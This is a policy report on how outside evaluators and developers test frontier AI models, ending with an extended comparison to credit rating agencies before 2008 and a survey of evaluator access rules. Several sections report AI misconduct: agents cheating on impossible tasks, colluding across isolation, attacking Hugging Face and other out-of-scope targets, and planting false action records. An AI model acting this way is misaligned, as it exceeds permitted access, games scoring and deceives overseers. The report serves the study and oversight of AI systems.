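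The rate also depends on the prompt. Apollo saw no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. Two evaluators with identical access could therefore report different rates just because only one of them explained the harm in its prompt.

### Where OpenAI and outsiders tested the same thing

The system card for Astra allows more comparisons because OpenAI describes its own tests alongside those of outsiders. OpenAI had more access than any outside evaluator, so these comparisons can also suggest what outsiders miss. Figures in brackets are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

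| Question | Outside result | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SecureBio's virology questions | SecureBio: 57.8% | About 60%, leaving out refusals |
| Follows instructions about what to write in its reasoning | AISI: 93% (48%) | 60.9% (16.1%) |
| Handles dangerous biology requests safely | SecureBio: 82.9% (66.2%) | 99.8% (94.3%) for severe requests, 97.0% (91.1%) for dual-use ones |
| Breaks into fully hardened targets | Irregular: no successes | Succeeded against a browser and an operating system |
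| Attacks targets outside its task | AISI: 12% of runs | None (55.4%) |
| Gives in to jailbreaks | Four private organisations: none that met OpenAI's criteria | Found additional jailbreaks |

The two virology scores agree closely. OpenAI's raw score of 55.8% counts refusals as wrong answers. SecureBio excludes refused questions, and doing the same with OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. The match is good evidence that neither team made a serious mistake in running the test. But both used SecureBio's questions, so if results on those questions overstate how much a model could help in a laboratory, both scores are affected.

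By asking different questions, SecureBio found that Astra's improvement was uneven, which a second evaluator repeating the virology test would not have discovered. Astra set records on two versions of that test, but it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another set of questions (61.6% against 67.6%).

AISI and OpenAI also agree that Astra can control its written reasoning much better than Sol. Their percentages differ a lot, but OpenAI's figure is for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, and both found that control weakens as the reasoning gets longer, so sample length could explain much of the difference between their percentages.

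SecureBio and OpenAI agree on the direction of change in biology safeguards but not on the level. Both found that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than Sol and is slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think almost nothing was left to fix. SecureBio's figure is lower, even though it tested a version with safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone. This is probably because they used different requests and different standards for refusal. SecureBio decided for itself which requests a model should refuse, while OpenAI applied its own policy.

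### Three disagreements about Astra

Irregular and OpenAI disagree about whether Astra can defeat well-protected software, which matters because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability refers to hardened targets. Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of its seven "Elite" challenges. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such an attack.

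OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access, the target's source code and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had broken through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual ones. It needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, and it may have given Astra less time or fewer agents. None of OpenAI's advantages in this test required access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator with enough time and tokens could probably have found the same thing through an API. This case supports the view that effort limits what an evaluator can find.

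AISI and OpenAI disagree about whether Astra stays within its task, and AISI, the outside evaluator, found more cases where it didn't. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and added an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs, but in only 0.4% when AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits.

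Both teams may be right about the situations they tested. A planted server and an apparently open internet connection offer different opportunities to cross a boundary, and Astra may have behaved as it did in AISI's test because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI warns that its result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. A team with less access found a problem because it thought of a different test, so shared access hadn't hidden the problem from everyone.

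The jailbreak tests fit the critics' argument better. Four private organisations tried to get past Astra's safeguards with the same grey-box access. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help the method unlocks and how far it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches did find additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. Its testers had deeper access than the outsiders, and one part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

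The four organisations whose reports matched may not have missed anything that OpenAI found with deeper access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks it found met the criteria it set for the outside testers. It also blocked those jailbreaks, and if it did so before the outside tests began, the four organisations were right about the version they received. Even if they did miss something, computing power may have mattered more than access.

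### Joint tests by governments

Joint tests should offer better comparisons, because several teams study one model at the same time. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had begun joint testing with its US counterpart, now called CAISI. The two institutes published reports that year on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reports left out their test settings, so readers can't tell whether a difference between the teams' scores came from their methods.

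In November 2024 the UK, US and Singaporean institutes also led an international exercise on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. When anyone can download a model, no developer limits the testers' access, so differences between their results must come from the tests themselves. Such an exercise can help improve testing methods, but it can't show what testers miss when they share an access limit. Newer models also differ too much from the ones tested for these results to carry over.

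### When a later test gives a different answer

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would lead by three or more almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that no model, including the earlier Mythos version, had done this before. Together, the results are fairly good evidence of a real improvement.

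The first result was right for the checkpoint tested, but Anthropic went on to improve the model. AISI concludes that its estimates can change significantly with later versions of the same model. Even if five evaluators had tested the first checkpoint and agreed, their results would have been out of date when the next one arrived.

Token budgets make the comparison less clear. The Decoder reports that performance in the first test kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so that checkpoint might have done better with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, however, judged that the performance curve for Mythos Preview had flattened.

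Safeguards can also fail after release, as they did with Fable 5. Such a failure counts against outside evaluators only if they had first vouched for the safeguards, and sometimes they have no chance to. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI was unable to test that version properly, so later findings about its safeguards will neither confirm nor refute a judgement by AISI.

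### What OpenAI's logs showed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research come to its offices to study the agents' behaviour. Over three visits totalling six days, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

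METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the exercise would be scored, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task.

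An ordinary test before release would have missed most of this, for two reasons:

- About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a test before release would never have covered it.
- The agents achieved things together that METR thinks even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. An evaluator who gives one copy of a model one task at a time won't see this.

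Even one of the investigators was surprised. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot".

The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had already reported that Sol cheated frequently, and the logs support that finding. They also show that copies of Sol would cooperate with other agents to cheat, which METR's test hadn't shown.

Finding this out about Sol didn't require access to its weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test in which an agent finds a message board with improper instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. An outside evaluator could have run a similar test on Sol through an API before its release, but would first have had to think of it, whereas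 OpenAI learned what to test for from the logs.

For the first two visits of the investigation, METR worked mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received a much broader set, and it significantly revised its report after both return visits. If METR had stopped after the first visit, its conclusions would have rested on evidence OpenAI had selected, even if many other investigators had read the same transcripts and agreed.

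METR also had to leave much of the reading to Sol, one of the models under investigation, and can't rule out that Sol misled it. Agents had planted false records of actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the ones METR noticed were small tests and easy to spot.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with AI tools. In this case METR had transcripts and interviews, but it couldn't run the internal model. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

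OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two reports doesn't count as separate confirmation.

### How few cases allow a verdict

A case would confirm that shared access hides danger if several outside evaluators reassured the public about a model and someone with deeper access then found the danger in the same version. None of the cases here clearly fits that description. The jailbreak tests of Astra come closest, but OpenAI doesn't give the timing or severity of what it found. The Hugging Face incident mostly involved a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and evaluators could have tested Sol's part in it through an API.

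Evidence that agreement was justified is just as scarce. To produce it, someone with deeper access would have to search a model that outsiders had found safe, find nothing new and publish the result. If nobody discovers a problem after a release, the outside evaluators may have been right, or nobody may have looked in the right place.

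## How credit rating agencies failed together before 2008

AI evaluators' record is too short to judge how much their agreement is worth, but credit rating agencies have a longer one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch gave top ratings to thousands of investments built from American home loans. They relied on loan data from the companies selling the investments. The agencies usually agreed on the ratings, but within a few years they had cut most of them.

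The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, investigated the rating agencies, as did a Senate subcommittee and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. The Senate investigators studied only Moody's and S&P (Insurance Journal, 2011), so there is less evidence about Fitch.

### How a pool of home loans got its rating

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. It splits that right into layers called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, the lowest tranche takes the losses first, and the top tranche loses nothing until the ones below it are worthless. Rating agencies grade each tranche. The best grade, triple-A (AAA), means they think a loss is extremely unlikely.

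*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that issuers, the companies that create and sell these securities, typically got a triple-A rating for 70% to 85% of a deal. They sold many of the lower tranches to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of tranches divided into new tranches. Most of a CDO could be rated triple-A even if none of the tranches in the pool had that rating.

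Ratings mattered because regulations restricted many pension funds, insurers and banks to highly rated investments, or let them hold less capital against those investments. The three agencies followed similar steps, which the SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) describes:

1. The issuer sent the agency a data file on the loans, with details such as the size of each loan, the value and location of the home and the borrower's credit history. It also proposed a set of tranches.
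2. The agency's model used the records of earlier loans to estimate how many of the new ones would default, and how much money investors would lose.
3. An analyst worked out how much loss the lower tranches had to absorb before the top one deserved triple-A. The issuer could adjust the tranches to fit.
4. A committee at the agency voted on the ratings. The issuer usually paid only if the agency issued them.

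None of the three agencies tried to verify the loan data, and the law did not require them to. They disclosed this publicly and relied on the issuer's promise that the data were accurate.

US mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs, according to the Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

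Triple-A mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, according to Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018). That is far more than a triple-A rating implies, but far less than the downgrades suggest. CDOs built from mortgage securities did much worse. By Benmelech and Dlugosz's count, these CDOs account for 42% of the losses that banks and insurers had reported by early 2009.

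Investigators and economists have blamed loan data that nobody checked, similar assumptions in the agencies' models, and a system in which issuers paid for ratings and chose who gave them.

### Loan data that nobody checked

In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared issuers' loan files with outside records and found false information about the borrower's stake in the home for 7% to 14% of loans. For example, a file might show only one loan on a house when the borrower had taken out two. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar loans with accurate records. Pools that contained them did not sell at a discount, so investors evidently hadn't noticed.

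In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), Griffin and Maturana checked for more kinds of error: hidden second loans, owners who didn't live in the home as claimed, and inflated valuations. They found at least one in 48% of loans, and those loans were about 51% more likely to fall seriously behind on payments. The 48% is higher partly because it includes valuations, which are a matter of judgement, so some of those loans may not have involved dishonesty.

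A second agency could not catch these errors by reading the same loan file more carefully. The file was a shared limit, like a faulty checkpoint given to every AI evaluator. But the agencies could have used other evidence. Keith Johnson, a former president of Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loans for investment banks, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Clayton had offered its findings to the agencies. None accepted, and he thought any agency that did would have lost market share.

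The agencies' staff also knew that the data were often bad. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes an August 2006 email in which an S&P director wrote that there had been "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" for some time. The agencies therefore didn't know which particular entries were false partly because they chose not to find out.

### House prices and joint defaults

A top tranche is safe only if the loans beneath it don't all fail together. If one borrower loses a job and another falls ill, their defaults are mostly unrelated, and such defaults average out in a large pool. But a nationwide fall in house prices affects every borrower at once.

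Benmelech and Dlugosz give a simple version of a model that Moody's used, in which every loan shares an underlying risk of default, p̃, that varies with the economy. Let p̄ be its average and D the number of defaults among n loans. The variance of the share that defaults is then

Var(D/n) = p̄(1 − p̄)/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Var(p̃)

The first term measures individual bad luck and shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The second measures shared risk, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, which an issuer can't diversify away by adding more loans. Adding more evaluators likewise can't close a gap in access that they all share.

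The table uses an invented example to compare this risk with the effect of false data. A pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20 default. The second and third rows add misreporting on roughly the scale that the two studies found. The last row keeps the average risk at 10% but assumes a one-in-ten chance that prices fall everywhere. Each loan has a 55% chance of default if they do and a 5% chance if they don't.

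| Assumption | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| Accurate data, unrelated defaults | 0.08% |
| 10% of loans misreported and 70% riskier | 0.2% |
| 48% of loans misreported and 51% riskier | About 1% |
| Accurate data, but a shared risk of falling prices | 10% |

In this comparison, even widespread misreporting does less damage than ignoring the shared risk. The comparison doesn't account for how the two interact. A borrower with a hidden second loan is especially likely to default when prices fall. Even so, the comparison suggests that false data alone would not have produced a failure on this scale.

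According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, investors expected gains in one region to make up for losses in another, but this did not happen when house prices fell across the country. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made the mistake worse. On average, 70% of the assets in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied were securities backed by home loans, and about three-quarters dated from 2005 and 2006. An agency that treated tranches from different regions as separate risks was often counting the same risk several times.

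The agencies had little to test their assumptions against, because many of the loans were of a new type and the data came mostly from years of rising house prices. Scott Simon of the investment company PIMCO said at the time that the agencies' methods were too lenient for loans with so little history, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Moody's formula estimated how much money investors would lose, while S&P's estimated the chance of a default. Yet S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated, and Moody's matched each of the others about 70% of the time. Accurate raters would agree too, so this agreement doesn't show that the agencies shared a mistake. The stronger evidence is that ratings from agencies with different formulas failed at the same time and mainly on the same kind of asset.

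### Issuers who paid and chose

Early in the twentieth century, rating agencies sold their ratings to investors, but by the 2000s the issuers paid for them. An issuer could also ask several agencies for a provisional opinion and hire the most generous, a practice called rating shopping. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex financial products.

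Internal emails show that competition for business affected decisions. In 2004, S&P managers planned to discuss changing their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". A Moody's manager noted in 2003 that the company's share of ratings for securities based on commercial property loans had dropped from 84% to 75%, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. Former analysts told Senate investigators that Moody's had fired people for being too conservative. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, its managers were asked by email whether they should worry that its share of new CDOs had fallen to 94%.

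Emails can show pressure but not how many ratings it changed. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for its effect in about 28,000 tranches that CDOs had bought. They asked whether tranches rated by only one agency did worse, as they might if the issuer had hired a lenient agency and avoided the rest.

When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and year, those with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more than one. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. Without adjusting for type and year, the pattern is reversed. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three, possibly because riskier and more complicated deals needed more ratings.

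Among tranches initially rated triple-A, those with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two, although the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in another version of the calculation. Tranches with three ratings were only 1.4 points less likely to be downgraded than those with two. In the full sample, a third rating was, if anything, associated with a higher chance of downgrade.

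Tranches with a single rating may have been worse from the start, because an issuer who expected a harsh second opinion could choose not to ask for one. A second agency may therefore not have discovered anything, even though the pattern resembles the earlier example of evaluators with the same access, where a second opinion was valuable and a third was nearly worthless. In December 2005, S&P updated its CDO criteria and put tranches from 18 deals under review. Of those deals, 14 had no rating from anyone else, which supports this explanation.

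Rating shopping can't be the whole explanation, because more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz add that this doesn't rule out pressure from issuers. An issuer who can threaten to drop one of two agencies may get lenient ratings from both.

Issuers also pay for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. Agencies downgraded about 30% of these bonds in the recession of 2001–2002, but the average fall was only 1.8 steps on the rating scale. Structured securities such as mortgage tranches fell by about five steps on average in 2007 and 2008. So payment by issuers alone doesn't cause a collapse like the one in mortgages. It seems to have been more harmful when the product was new, the models were untested and issuers could redesign a deal until it got the rating they wanted.

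The agencies' own accounts suggest that many people there believed their ratings. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) states that in early 2007 Moody's thought the mortgage securities it rated were sufficiently protected. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, said he hadn't thought its CDO ratings were wrong, but he also said the company was spending far too little on getting them right. These witnesses had reputations to protect, but their accounts fit the evidence that the models had a real blind spot.

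The agencies' mistaken view of house prices probably explains most of the failure's size, and the way they earned their money helps explain why it lasted. An agency that corrected its model alone would have lost business to the other two, so competition rewarded all three for keeping a lenient assumption, even without an agreement among them. False loan data added to the losses and made them harder to foresee. The evidence isn't good enough to say what percentage of the failure each cause explains.

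### Opening the loan data to other agencies

After the crisis, the SEC tried to make it easier for rating agencies to challenge each other's ratings. Since June 2010, its Rule 17g-5 has required issuers of structured securities to post the information they give a hired agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use that information to publish their own ratings. An agency that looks at the data on ten or more deals in a year must rate at least 10% of them, so that it doesn't use the data only to study its competitors.

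SEC staff reviewed the rule for Congress in 2012 and found that it had produced very few unsolicited ratings, although some agencies published comments on deals whose issuers had hired a competitor. The rule gave agencies information but no income, and rating a complicated deal takes skilled staff. An agency that criticised an issuer for free also might not get that issuer's next contract.

The rule also addressed only some of the causes. It could have exposed an agency that bent its standards for a client, but it did nothing about false entries in the loan file, because every agency would still read the same file. When the SEC proposed new disclosure rules, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for fair lending, similarly argued that letting more agencies rate the same products was not enough and that the SEC should require more checking of the underlying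 data.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required yearly SEC examinations of the agencies and led to a rule that issuers of registered securities must review the underlying loans themselves. But issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which a neutral board would assign an agency to each deal, but the SEC did not adopt one. The Senate subcommittee proposed that the SEC rank agencies by how accurate their ratings turned out to be.

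### How far AI evaluators resemble rating agencies

The closest parallel is evaluators' reliance on what AI developers tell them about a model. METR assumed without checking that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true, much as the agencies relied on an issuer's promises. Evaluators can also share assumptions that no developer imposed on them, such as a standard token budget. Developers usually decide which evaluators to invite. None of the cases described so far involves a developer dropping an evaluator over a harsh report, but outsiders would struggle to notice if this happened where contracts restrict what evaluators may publish.

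The biggest difference is that evaluators test the model itself. A rating agency doing the same would have telephoned borrowers and visited their homes. METR watched GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task after OpenAI's own test had found no such attacks. Evaluators therefore have a good chance of detecting false claims about a model's ordinary behaviour, but have a good chance of detecting false claims about how the developer trained it only if they can inspect the training or use deeper access to look for its effects.

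Evaluators also usually don't issue a grade, whereas a triple-A rating let a fund manager buy a security without reading anything else about it. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three incompatible estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. Without a grade, an evaluation is harder to mistake for a guarantee, but a government official or journalist who reduces three long reports to "three evaluators found no serious problem" turns them into something like a grade.

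Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it couldn't learn enough in the time available. A rating agency that did the same would usually have lost its fee. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results. Terms like these remove one of the pressures that kept the rating agencies lenient, although evaluators may still want a developer to invite them back.

The rating agencies' record shows that publishing limitations is less of a safeguard than it seems. The agencies said that they didn't verify loan data. Moody's also published warnings about the mortgage market from July 2003, and S&P published an article in September 2005 about who would suffer when house prices fell. Investors kept buying triple-A securities, and the agencies kept rating them. The warnings had little effect because they rarely changed a rating, and the rating determined whether a fund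 could buy.

The rating agencies got regular evidence of whether their ratings were right, an advantage that AI evaluators lack. They rated tens of thousands of similar securities, and monthly payment records showed whether borrowers were paying. The agencies' mistake came to light within about two years of the worst loans. Tillman (2007), an S&P executive, told a Senate committee in September 2007 that there had been no widespread defaults of mortgage-backed securities, but by the following January her company was downgrading them by the thousand. AI evaluators report on only a few models a year and have no monthly record to show whether a model they found safe is in fact safe, so they may take much longer to discover a shared mistake.

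## What rules, standards and company pledges offer evaluators

Rating agencies got access to their competitors' loan data because a regulator ordered issuers to share it, but AI evaluators mostly get whatever access a developer agrees to give them. The European Union has a code describing the access evaluators should receive, and evaluators and researchers have proposed their own standards. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let selected evaluators work inside the companies.

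### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act allows the European Commission to fine developers, but the Code gives evaluators no right to demand access.

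Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter covers what a team needs to evaluate a model:

- **Model access.** The team should have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought. It should also have the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.
- **Information.** This includes the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate to the risk and the method.
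- **Time.** The team needs long enough to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an indication of what is adequate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources.** The team needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot bugs or refusals that lower a score artificially.

A developer that interpreted all of this generously and followed it would remove most of the limits evaluators now share. But the terms "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave a lot to the developer's judgement, at least until the Commission challenges it.

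These conditions apply first to the developer's own teams. Appendix 3.5 also requires the developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, and to give them adequate access, information, time and resources, subject to the Code's security rules. In practice, the same wording may lead to quite different access, because an internal team already works on the servers that hold the weights, while an outside team can't read activations until the developer builds a secure way to do it. As an extra protection for outside evaluators, the Code bars the developer from storing or analysing their test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

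A developer is exempt from external testing in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating work, but if shared access limits hid a danger in the earlier model, the mistake could carry over to the new one. The second is when the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

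Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of 20 business days. The 20-day figure is only indicative and some methods need less time, so the shortfall doesn't prove a breach.

### State laws and voluntary standards

American state laws do less about access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law doesn't entitle an evaluator to a particular checkpoint, a helpful-only version or a minimum testing period. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the California model and also relies mainly on disclosure. Such disclosures can help readers judge how much several reports are worth, but they don't give evaluators better access.

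The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If evaluators all describe their conditions in the same format, readers can see which limits they shared.

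*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. (The levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier grade the access itself.)

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a system that relies heavily on information from the company. The paper calls it the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
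- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company.

According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. Five AAL-1 audits can't substitute for one AAL-2 audit, because all five may rely on the same unchecked statement. The paper also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor as issuers of mortgage securities did.

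### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

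METR was the first to get this kind of access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

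Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow question | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like access | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards.

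For METR, this removes several limits of an ordinary pre-release test. Its team doesn't have to finish in a week, and it can look for problems in how the company trains and monitors its models. Earlier evaluators had to ask the company about these and trust its answers. The ban on architecture details is more of an obstacle to studying a model's internals, because researchers usually need to know how a model is built to interpret its activations. SecureBio's work is narrower and doesn't have the same benefits. If both groups reported nothing alarming about biology, only METR could have searched widely for evidence that Anthropic's report left out.

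Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These objections are mainly about independence, but the threat of withdrawal also affects what evaluators can find out. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, and so do other evaluators who depend on the same company.

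Companies may also limit what evaluators can learn from comparing developers. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, describes two measures under discussion to prevent leaks of trade secrets. One would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and the other would have company staff observe the evaluators at work. The restriction on working at two companies could make it harder for a single team to notice a weakness that two developers share.

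### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge in September. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors, each with a different task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo has the most detailed plan. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

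1. Training did not encourage subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Developers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with training run results that include the available reasoning and rewards. Apollo will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. METR previously had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that training hadn't directly pressured a model to hide misaligned reasoning. Apollo can use the rewards and reasoning to look for such pressure itself.

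METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and use the run's monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can run elicitation experiments. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

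Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals during training, which is potentially a big change from the black-box access that outside evaluators usually get. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns, which may be useful to the public, but its work seems less like an outside check than the other three assessments.

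Transluce will review whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. It can read the models' raw chains of thought, a large number of past transcripts and selected internal evaluations. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

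| Evaluator and developer | Information | Model versions | Internals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for risk staff | – | Architecture off limits | Ongoing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | – | – | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, training data, rewards, monitoring systems | Selected models and training checkpoints | – | Four months |
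| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Relevant checkpoints from that run | – | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models in training | Yes | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | A handful, including at least one internal model | – | Six weeks |

A dash means that the announcements and news reports described here give no details.

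Some of the OpenAI assessors no longer depend on a single checkpoint just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because those incidents arose much earlier in development.

But the assessors share important limits. OpenAI decides which models and records each of them can use. Much of the evidence is transcripts and logs that OpenAI's own systems produced, so if those systems failed to record something, several assessors could miss it.

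### The September pledge and the November terms

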